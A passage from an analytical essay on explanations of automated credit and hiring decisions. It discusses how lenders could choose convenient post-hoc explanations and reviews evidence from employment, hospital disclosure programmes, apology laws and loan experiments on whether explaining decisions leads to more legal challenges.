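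Maria could not detect any of this from her letter. An outside examiner would need at least to submit test cases to the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that anyone with that access should ignore the company's explanations and test the model directly for discrimination. An examiner who also had the source code and training data could rule out tampering, but even then could seldom show that one standard explanation method was right and another wrong. Researchers have also shown that companies could manipulate post-hoc explanations.

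In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six post-hoc methods on several datasets and found that the methods often gave conflicting explanations. Practitioners tended to resolve the conflict with rules of thumb. No single rate of disagreement applies to lenders, because the rate depends on the data, the model and how one measures agreement.

These experiments show that a company could choose a convenient explanation, but they do not show that any lender has done so. A regulator could limit this choice by fixing the method, settings and reference group in advance. The prescribed explanation would be no truer than the alternatives, but the company could no longer pick a different method for each awkward case. The company would still choose the model, which is why Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society that will not allow companies any such discretion would have to forbid black-box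 models for these decisions.

### Choosing what the applicant learns

Lenders have to be somewhat selective, since a letter listing hundreds of features would overwhelm most people. Barocas and colleagues argue that choosing which features to include gives the lender a new kind of power over the applicant, even though the law requires explanations partly to give the applicant some power back.

A well-meaning lender would try to name the change that is easiest for Maria to make. But it doesn't know whether she could get a pay rise, or whether she is caring for a sick parent and can't work longer hours. To find out, it would have to collect more information about her life, and she might reasonably object to that more than to a badly chosen explanation.

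A lender could also choose which explanation to give with its own profit in mind. Suppose 90 points would get Maria a loan at 18 per cent interest and 105 points would get her one at 9 per cent. If the lender tells her she needs to earn $12,000 more, it directs her towards the expensive loan. She would need to earn $27,000 more to qualify for the cheaper one, and she may not know it exists.

Counterfactuals are also biased because the methods that generate them usually look for the smallest or easiest change. A decision may depend heavily on something the applicant cannot change, such as her race, even if a modest rise in income would have reversed it. Barocas and colleagues warn that she could then believe the outcome had been under her control. A list of principal reasons is less helpful as advice but better at showing what the lender held against her.

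### A promise the lender may not keep

Maria could easily read the letter about income as an offer. If she finds a new job at $56,000 and applies again a month later, her points for income rise to 56, but her points for time in her current job fall from 10 to zero. She has 80 points, and the lender refuses her again because she would have needed $66,000 in a new job.

The original statement was true only if everything else stayed the same, and the letter had not told her that time in her job counted. Barocas and colleagues use a similar example to show that changing one feature in real life often changes others.

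Maria might instead get a pay rise from her current employer, but by then the lender might have updated its model and raised the pass mark to 95. Lenders routinely retrain credit models as the economy and borrowers' behaviour change. Sandra Wachter and colleagues have therefore argued that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, a proposal that Barocas and colleagues discuss. If Maria made the recommended change, the lender would have to approve her even if its model had since changed.

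That would protect people who spend months following a lender's advice. It would also force the lender to make some loans it now expects to lose money on, and a lender free to choose would probably give vaguer reasons instead. An expiry date, such as six months after the letter, would limit the cost, and Maria would know how long she could rely on the advice.

### The charge of insincerity

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, call many post-hoc explanations "insincere-by-design", though they do not mean that the software intends to deceive anyone. They mainly criticise methods that build a second, simpler model to imitate the real one and then report the simpler model's reasons as if they were the real model's.

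Their example is an imaginary law school that uses a neural network to assess applicants by admission test score and college grades. The network's boundary between acceptance and rejection is a curve, but the school explains it with a straight line that fits well for typical applicants. For an applicant with a very high test score of 175, the line puts the required grade average at about 3.0, but the network requires about 3.4, so she could follow the explanation exactly and be rejected again.

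The school could draw a separate line for each applicant, fitted to the part of the curve nearest her. But then the rule it gives one applicant may imply that it should have accepted another applicant it rejected. If the two compare letters, they will see that the school did not apply either rule to everyone.

Babic and Cohen compare this with a case in which a prisoner asks a court clerk why a judge refused him parole. The clerk notices that everyone released that morning had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner he was refused because he doesn't have one. The pattern is real, but the judge may never have considered diplomas. The prisoner could spend a year earning one that makes no difference.

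According to Babic and Cohen, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that an explanation need not give the actual reason for a decision, as long as it shows that the decision can be justified. On this view, a bank could cite an applicant's low income if her income is in fact low and that would be a legitimate ground for refusal, even if the model rejected her for another reason. Babic and Cohen answer that people who ask for a reason ordinarily want the one that led to the decision.

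Hadfield's standard would be risky where discrimination is possible. A bank that refused someone a loan because of her race could truthfully say that her income was low. The refusal would still be illegal, but the bank's explanation would help conceal the discrimination. The standard already conflicts with US credit law, which requires a lender's reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

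The charge of insincerity fits some explanations better than others. If a lender changes the income figure in Maria's application, reruns the real model and finds that she passes, the resulting counterfactual is a true statement about that model. It may mislead her by what it leaves out, but it involves no imitation. Reasons taken directly from a scorecard also describe the real system.

Babic and Cohen would prefer companies to use models simple enough to understand directly, though they accept that these are sometimes less accurate. In their law school example, a simple model makes nine mistakes about 150 applicants and a neural network makes six. But the simple model wrongly rejects one applicant and the network wrongly rejects two, so the applicants who most want an explanation would not necessarily be worse off with the simple model.

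### Whether a partial explanation can correct errors

Defenders of short explanations can reply that one accurate reason is often enough to expose a mistake. In its second circular, the CFPB gave exposing mistakes as one purpose of adverse action notices.

Suppose Maria has nine years of credit history, but a credit bureau has left her oldest card out of her file. If the lender names credit history as a reason, she may check the file and find the missing card. Correcting the file would add 12 points, which is enough for her to pass. If the lender tells her only that she needed to earn $12,000 more, she will start looking for a better-paid job.

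The reply is therefore right about errors in the features that an explanation names, but much weaker for errors elsewhere. Maria can still get a free copy of her credit report under federal law, but the letter about income gives her little reason to check the dates in the report. If the letter listed several reasons, one of them would be more likely to point to the mistake.

Showing a customer the data behind a refusal would help her more. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from January 2027 Colorado banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them, and give them a way to correct it. The statute's own list of disclosures is narrower, so how much a customer sees may depend on the attorney general's rules.

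### When vagueness is safer than silence

A lender with a duty to explain its decisions is usually safer sending a vague notice than none. A missing notice is an obvious breach that any applicant can report, but a vague one looks compliant, and a regulator may have to examine the model to show that it isn't.

A vague reason may also placate people. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) argues that explanations of automated decisions do little to restrain the software but can strengthen the authority of whoever uses it. It cites research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when the request came with an empty justification. This is weak evidence about refused loan applicants, because complying with a request is different from accepting a refusal, but it suggests why a company might prefer an uninformative letter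 to silence.

A lender also has little relationship with the applicant to protect. Bordt and colleagues point out that someone who gives explanations repeatedly has a reason to be truthful, because people will stop trusting her if they find out she isn't. But a refused applicant may receive only one letter from the lender.

An employer with no duty to explain gains less from vagueness because it can lawfully say nothing. If it does give a reason, even a bland one such as another candidate's more relevant experience, it may later have to defend that reason in court.

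The risk to the company depends largely on whether the reason it gives is broad or false. "Length of credit history" is broad, but it is true of Maria, and the lender can prove it from her points. If the lender instead cited her time in her current job, for which she got full marks, her lawyer could use the lender's scorecard to show that the reason was false. A false reason can help a claimant prove intentional discrimination.

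A selective but true explanation falls between these cases. If the software ranked credit history first and an employee replaced it with income in the explanation, the lender may have a record of both the original ranking and the change. A claimant who obtained that record in discovery would have evidence that someone had hidden the main reason, even though income did count against her. A lender that decides in advance how to select reasons, and applies that method to everyone, could much more easily defend an explanation that turns out to be incomplete.

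An organisation that sends vague letters is also less likely to be caught when the letters are examined individually than when they are examined together. A single applicant can rarely prove that her letter omitted the main reason. But if credit history was the largest shortfall for 2,000 refused applicants and none of their letters mentioned it, a regulator could find the omission by comparing the letters with the scores, without having to decide which post-hoc method was correct.

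## Whether explaining decisions leads to more challenges

Giving a vague explanation, or none, protects a firm only if a clear one would have led to more challenges. Managers and their lawyers often assume that it would. Researchers have tested this assumption on dismissed workers, injured patients and people shown hypothetical loan refusals, but hardly ever on people actually rejected by software.

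Most of these studies measure attitudes by asking people how fair a decision seemed or whether they would complain about it. Only a few count the claims people went on to file. Someone can feel badly treated and never call a lawyer, so a firm can learn about its legal costs from findings about fairness only if feelings of unfairness lead to claims.

### Dismissed workers

The best evidence on whether explaining decisions leads to more challenges comes from people who had lost their jobs. For *The Winding Road from Employee to Complainant* (2000), Allan Lind, Jerald Greenberg and colleagues interviewed 996 workers who had recently been fired or laid off. The National Science Foundation's grant record describes a plan to recruit them at state unemployment offices and interview some again later to find out who had filed a wrongful termination claim.

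Dismissed workers' claims were most closely related to how they felt the employer had treated them when it dismissed them, and to how much they expected to win. The management scholar Joel Brockner later wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that about 1 per cent of those who thought the process very fair had sued, compared with 17 per cent of those who thought it very unfair.

A firm should not expect an explanation alone to make that much difference. Fair treatment also includes courtesy and honesty, and a manager who explains a dismissal is probably polite too. Nobody assigned the workers to good or bad treatment at random. Some may have felt badly treated because their employer had discriminated against them, which would also have given them a reason to sue. After talking to a lawyer, others may have remembered the meeting as worse than it was.

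Dismissed workers also have more reason to sue than rejected applicants, because they have lost a wage and know colleagues they can compare themselves with. Neither is usually true of rejected applicants, so they may bring few claims that a good explanation could prevent.

### Job applicants

*Effects of explanations on applicant reactions* (Truxillo, Bodner and colleagues, 2009) combined 26 samples totalling 3,481 people. Compared with applicants who received no explanation, those who did thought the selection process was fairer and had different views of the employer. They were also more motivated when taking tests, and this accounted for a difference in their cognitive ability scores. The effect on perceived fairness was larger in real hiring than in laboratories, which is encouraging because laboratory volunteers have no job at stake.

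But an explanation can affect a test score only if the applicant gets it before the test. So at least some of these applicants were told why the employer used a test rather than why they had failed it. An employer can explain why it uses a test without saying anything about an individual applicant that she could later quote in court. Truxillo and colleagues' main results also concern attitudes and test performance, not legal claims.

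*To justify or excuse?* (2003), a meta-analysis of 54 samples covering decisions in general, found that explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and whether they cooperated, withdrew or retaliated. Explanations helped more when the outcome was bad for the person, such as when an application was refused.

Excuses calmed people better than justifications did. An employer that says a budget cut forced it to cancel the post is making an excuse, since it denies having had much choice. If it says that the applicant lacked the necessary experience, it is offering a justification, because it accepts responsibility and defends the decision. Honest reasons for an automated refusal are mostly justifications. A firm could give a false excuse instead, but it would risk giving a claimant evidence of pretext.

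### Hospitals that explain what went wrong

Doctors, like lenders and employers, have long worried that being open will lead to challenges, since a patient who is told about a mistake may sue. Some hospitals have tried telling patients anyway, and their insurers keep good records of claims.

The University of Michigan's health system used to pass patients' claims to defence lawyers, and a committee later decided whether to settle. In July 2001 it began investigating claims and telling patients what it had found. It admitted fault and offered compensation if it had made a mistake, and otherwise explained why it thought it hadn't and defended the claim. By February 2003 it was also looking for injuries that no patient had complained about.

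*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007. The first three rows of the table show monthly averages per 100,000 patient visits and hospital discharges.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All new claims | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Claims that became lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 |
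| Other claims | 4.90 | 3.77 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

Lawsuits fell by 65 per cent. Other claims also fell, though possibly by chance, so they did not replace the missing lawsuits. The count even included claims that began because the hospital told a patient about an injury.

Something else may have caused much of the improvement. Michigan had restricted malpractice lawsuits in 1994, and reported claims were falling across the state from 2000 to 2007. Kachalia and colleagues had no similar hospital for comparison. The health system's actuaries had predicted a steady rate of claims, and the actual rate was more than 25 per cent lower, but a forecast is much weaker evidence than a control group. One of the researchers also worked in the risk management department that ran the programme.

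Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems*, followed a similar programme at two teaching hospitals and some of their community hospitals from 2013 to 2015. Only 5 per cent of the cases led to malpractice claims or lawsuits. The study had no control group either, so it cannot show what the figure would have been if the hospitals had not had the programme.

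Duff-Brown's *In patient injury cases* (2017), a Stanford news article, reports that 60 of the 989 cases entered the programme because the patient had already given notice that she intended to sue. That is more than the 50 or so that 5 per cent represents, so some people may have changed their minds, though the figures do not show what individual patients did. The median payment was $75,000, against about $225,000 nationally for patients who won malpractice lawsuits. This comparison makes the programme look better than it should, because people with small injuries seldom take a case to a verdict. Liability insurers were among the funders.

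In about three-quarters of the cases, the hospital concluded that the care had met the proper standard, so most of the explanations were about why nobody was at fault. Mello thought these explanations had defused patients' anger and prevented lawsuits based on misunderstandings.

The strongest of these studies, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), compared trends at four Massachusetts hospitals before and after they adopted the programme with trends at similar hospitals that had not. Some of the four saw improvements in the rate of new claims and in legal defence costs. Other outcomes did not change significantly, and none of the hospitals did worse. These results are more modest than Michigan's and probably a better guide to what another hospital should expect. But with only four hospitals,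 the study could have missed a small increase in claims.

### Apologies without compensation

Research on apology laws suggests the opposite. Thirty-nine US states and the District of Columbia have laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. Legislators hoped that doctors would apologise more and patients would sue less.

McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *“Sorry” Is Never Enough*, tested this with eight years of records from a large malpractice insurer, covering about 90 per cent of US doctors in one specialty. The laws made little difference for doctors who regularly performed surgery, but for other doctors they increased the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. According to the press release, published by Newswise, the number of claims stayed the same, but claims against non-surgeons were 46 per cent more likely to become lawsuits,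 and payments more than doubled.

McMichael and colleagues attribute the difference to what patients already know. If a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, she will find out even without an apology. If another kind of doctor overlooks a symptom, the patient may blame her worsening illness on bad luck until he apologises. She can't use the apology in court, but she learns from it that he may have made a mistake.

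However, the data do not record whether doctors apologised. When Vanderbilt University (2017) announced an earlier version of the research, it acknowledged that the researchers could not know how many doctors had apologised and had assumed that the laws led doctors to apologise more often. The study therefore measures the effect of passing a law, and the link to what doctors said is an inference.

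Other studies of apology laws disagree. McMichael (2020), in *Insuring Apologies*, found that the laws raised malpractice premiums by between 10 and 16 per cent, or about $7,200 a year for an obstetrician. The review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a contrary result by the economists Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu, who found that payments were $32,342, or 13 per cent, lower in states with apology laws. Ho and Liu used a national database that includes only malpractice cases that ended in a payment, so it cannot show whether the laws led to more or fewer claims in total.

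Most apology laws protect only expressions of sympathy, so a doctor's explanation of what went wrong may still be used as evidence in court. The laws therefore encourage doctors to apologise without explaining. A lender's refusal letter gives an explanation but no apology. The hospital programmes provide both, along with compensation when the hospital is at fault.

An invented example shows why the combination could matter. A hospital injures or disappoints 1,000 patients, and made a mistake in 250 of those cases. If it says nothing, patients cannot tell whether theirs was one of the 250, and 4 per cent of each group sue.

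| Lawsuits | After a mistake (250 patients) | No mistake (750 patients) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Apology only | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Explanation, no offer | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Explanation and offer | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The apology alerts patients who have a good case but does not reassure the rest. A full explanation alerts the same patients, but also persuades half of the other would-be claimants that they have no case. The offer then gives the patients with a good case most of what they would have sued for.

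With different percentages, an explanation without an offer could easily lead to fewer challenges than silence. Nobody has measured these percentages separately. Kachalia and Kaufman likewise caution that the Michigan results may not apply to hospitals that disclose mistakes but offer no compensation.

A 2002 Pennsylvania law that requires hospitals to tell patients about serious events comes closer to testing disclosure as a legal duty. *Breaking the Silence*, a paper on why nurses do or do not disclose errors, summarises a study of the law. The number of claims per 1,000 admissions did not change, but disclosed claims settled for much more than undisclosed ones. Disclosure may have strengthened those claims. The events hospitals had to disclose were also probably the worst ones, and severe injuries cost more to settle whether or not anyone explains them.

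### Experiments with automated decisions

No published study appears to have compared the number of legal claims that follow automated decisions with and without explanations, partly because such claims are rare. If silence leads to two claims for every 10,000 refusals and explanations lead to five, as the hypothetical lender's managers feared, an experiment would need about 61,000 refused applicants in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 2 to 2.7, the point at which explaining began to cost the lender more than it saved, would take about 750,000 in each group. Only a very large lender could run that experiment, and in the US it could not legally withhold reasons from half the applicants it refused.

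The history of US lenders is not much help in showing whether explanations lead to more challenges. The law requires all of them to explain their decisions, so they can't be compared with lenders that don't.

In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) report the largest recent experiment, which they ran for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to measure whether people challenge decisions. They showed five imaginary credit applications to 8,860 adults recruited online. Participants had to imagine that they were the applicant and either accept or challenge the algorithm's decision. They earned money for each correct answer and knew that the algorithm could make mistakes.

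The algorithm had correctly approved one application and correctly refused another, but it had wrongly refused three more. In one, it used a debt collection record that did not match the applicant's details. In another, it used only debt collection records and did not take into account an income of £180,000. In the third, it did not take into account relevant information, including an income of £280,000.

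Each participant received one of four types of explanation at random. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the average for past applicants, but not how the algorithm used them. Another showed only the features that affected the decision, how important each was and whether it counted for or against the applicant. A third combined elements of both, and the last added the exact rule. The table gives the percentage of people who responded correctly to each refusal, and the percentage who felt confident they could challenge a wrong decision.

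| | Data | Features | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the correct refusal | 94 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| Challenged the wrong data | 92 | 94 | 94 | 92 |
| Challenged reliance on one feature | 77 | 71 | 71 | 59 |
| Challenged the missing features | 51 | 40 | 36 | 31 |
| Felt confident | 72 | 78 | 76 | 76 |

More detail about the algorithm did not increase unfounded challenges. About 6 per cent of participants challenged the correct refusal whichever explanation they saw. But more detail reduced justified challenges to bad reasoning, while making people more confident that they could spot it. Belton and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it and forgot to ask whether the rule was sensible. The extra information may also have made the errors harder to notice.

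A firm that wanted fewer challenges might therefore benefit from publishing a clear but faulty rule. That would be hard to reconcile with the view that explanations mainly protect the applicant, and it fits the earlier argument that explanations can strengthen the authority of whoever gives them.

The experiment can't show whether giving an explanation is riskier than giving none, because every participant received one. Belton and colleagues left out a group with no explanation because they thought it would be uninformative to ask people to judge a decision they knew nothing about. Participants also needed only a click to challenge a decision. Three of the four refusals they saw were wrong, a far higher proportion than a lender could sustain and stay in business, so they may have become more suspicious than real applicants would be.

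*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) varied whether its 267 participants received an explanation of an imaginary loan decision. Explanations made people think they had been fairly informed, and the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Adding human oversight had no detectable effect. This supports the idea that explanations placate people, but the study was small and the participants had not applied for the loan themselves.

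The opportunity to argue may matter to people as much as the reasons do. In workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States, participants described AI as rigid and unable to make allowances (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020, *A cold, technical decision-maker*). Woodruff and colleagues call the missing quality "negotiability", the ability to go beyond the formal criteria in an unusual case. An accurate explanation of rigid criteria would not provide negotiability. The participants discussed hypothetical systems in groups, so their comments suggest what people might want from an organisation but give little indication of how often they would complain.

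Theoretical work gives another reason to doubt that explanations would lead to many more challenges. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes advice on how to get a better decision from grounds for overturning the one already made. A lender that tells an applicant to pay off a loan shows her what to do next, but she has something to contest if it tells her that it refused her because many people in her neighbourhood default. The paper argues that counterfactuals and other common explanation methods are of limited value for contesting decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that people who want to change a past decision also need suitable legal protections. If these papers are right, a lender can send many counterfactuals without giving claimants much they could use to challenge its decisions.

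### How far the older evidence applies

The hospital studies count real claims, so they are the most useful evidence on the legal risk. But hospitals differ from lenders in ways that could change the result.

Patients usually know that something has gone wrong, even if they do not know why. An applicant who is refused a loan knows only that she did not get it, and the lender may have been right to refuse her. She is like a patient whose doctor overlooked a symptom, since neither can tell a mistake from bad luck. Apology laws seemed to increase lawsuits specifically among such patients, and a letter that revealed a mistake or an unlawful reason could likewise make the applicant more likely to sue.

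Most letters would reveal neither. If a lender refuses people mainly for real debts and missed payments, nearly all its explanations will resemble the three-quarters of hospital cases in which nobody was at fault. Such explanations can prevent claims based on a misunderstanding, but only if people would otherwise have brought them. The hypothetical lender faced only two claims a year when it gave no explanations, so explaining could prevent at most two, while the number it could add has no such limit. A hospital that faces dozens of lawsuits a year could prevent many more by calming people down.

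Individual lawsuits over explanations are also less likely than in medicine because less money is at stake. A badly injured patient may have a claim worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and lawyers will take her case for a share of it. A person wrongly refused a $5,000 loan has lost too little to interest most lawyers, however much her letter reveals. A lawyer who does take an interest will therefore want to find other applicants with the same complaint.

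Instead of paying compensation as a hospital might, a lender can reconsider the application. If an applicant reports that the credit bureau has confused her with someone else, and the lender corrects the file and approves her, she has little left to sue over. An employer that has already filled the post cannot undo its mistake so easily. The medical evidence therefore applies best to organisations that are able and willing to reverse a decision, and offers little reassurance to one that gives honest reasons but refuses to reconsider.

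In the employment evidence, dismissed workers who felt fairly treated sued less, but courtesy probably contributed to that feeling, and an automated rejection may not allow for much of it. An applicant who gets a list of factors from a no-reply address might learn more about the decision without feeling better treated.

### One explanation and thousands of recipients

Averages from hospitals also obscure a risk that is larger for software. A lender that explains a refusal may reveal a rule it has applied to everybody, whereas a hospital that explains an overlooked symptom usually reveals one doctor's mistake about one patient.

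Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people and truthfully tells 400 of them that the default rate at their college counted against them. Perhaps 399 accept this or are indifferent. One shows the letter to a lawyer, who suspects that college is a proxy for race and looks for others who received the same letter. The lender would then face a group action, even though a survey would show that the explanations had satisfied more than 99 per cent of recipients.

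Even a small increase in the chance of a group action would cancel the benefit of calming everyone else. If explanations prevented one ordinary claim a year, at $50,000, but raised the annual chance of a $5 million group action by one percentage point, the lender would gain nothing on average. Research is unlikely to detect a change that small. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent a year would require about 2,300 years of lenders' records, such as ten years from 230 lenders, for lenders that explain their decisions and the same amount for lenders that don't. A study of four hospitals could not detect it, and neither could an experiment in which people judge loan applications one at a time.

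The risk depends on the reasons given in the letters. If 400 letters cite missed payments, comparing them shows only that 400 people missed payments. A lender that uses college default rates faces more risk from accurate letters, and would have to consider whether to keep using the feature. Withholding explanations does not remove the risk, because applicants can find each other by comparing rejections, as the group action against Workday shows. Without letters, though, the lawyer would have had to guess that the college was a factor.

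In Belton and colleagues' study, fewer than a third of participants who saw the exact rule noticed that the algorithm had ignored relevant information. Most applicants might therefore never spot a flaw in a lender's reasoning, but a group action needs only one person who does. Lawyers who specialise in discrimination are also likely to be better at spotting flaws than people recruited for an online survey.

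### Appeals and lawsuits

Explanations could lead to more appeals but fewer lawsuits. A firm that counts both as "challenges" would mistake appeals, which are a cheap way to correct errors, for a legal threat.

Suppose clear letters raise the hypothetical lender's appeals from 50 a year to 250, and each takes $80 of an employee's time. The 200 extra appeals cost $16,000. If they uncover the 60 wrongly refused applicants who are worth $1,000 each, the lender is $44,000 better off, and 60 people who might have complained elsewhere become its customers. The other 140 extra appeals fail, but those applicants get an answer.

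Michigan's experience was somewhat similar. Reports to its risk managers of possible harm rose from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008, while lawsuits fell. These reports are not the same as appeals, because staff made them as well as patients. But a manager who looked only at the number of reports would have thought openness was going badly.

An appeal carries some legal risk for a firm, because the firm's reply may contradict its original reasons. If 40 people make the same complaint about a feature and the firm does nothing, their rejected appeals will help to show that it knew about the problem.

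Explanations are also unlikely to produce useful appeals unless people have a way to appeal. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists barriers that remain even when people know why a system decided against them, such as the lack of an appeal procedure, or reviewers with unlimited discretion and no clear standard for a successful appeal. It argues that people also need access to evidence and effective remedies. For an organisation that fears lawsuits, the worst way to introduce explanations is probably without an appeal procedure, because dissatisfied people can then only give up or go to a regulator, a journalist or a lawyer.

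If a health insurer loses money on every mistake it corrects, it would be trying to avoid the appeals themselves, so evidence that explanations reduce litigation would not persuade it to explain more.
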